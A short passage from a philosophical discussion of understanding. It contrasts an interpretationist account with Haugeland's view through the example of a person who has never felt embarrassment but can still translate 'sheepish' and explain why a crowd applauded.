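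The same applies to a person who has never felt embarrassed. They could learn from watching others to choose the right German word for "sheepish" and to explain why the crowd applauded, without knowing what embarrassment feels like. An interpretationist would say they fully understand the anecdote, because treating them as someone who understands it predicts everything they say about it. Haugeland would say they had missed what the story is about.
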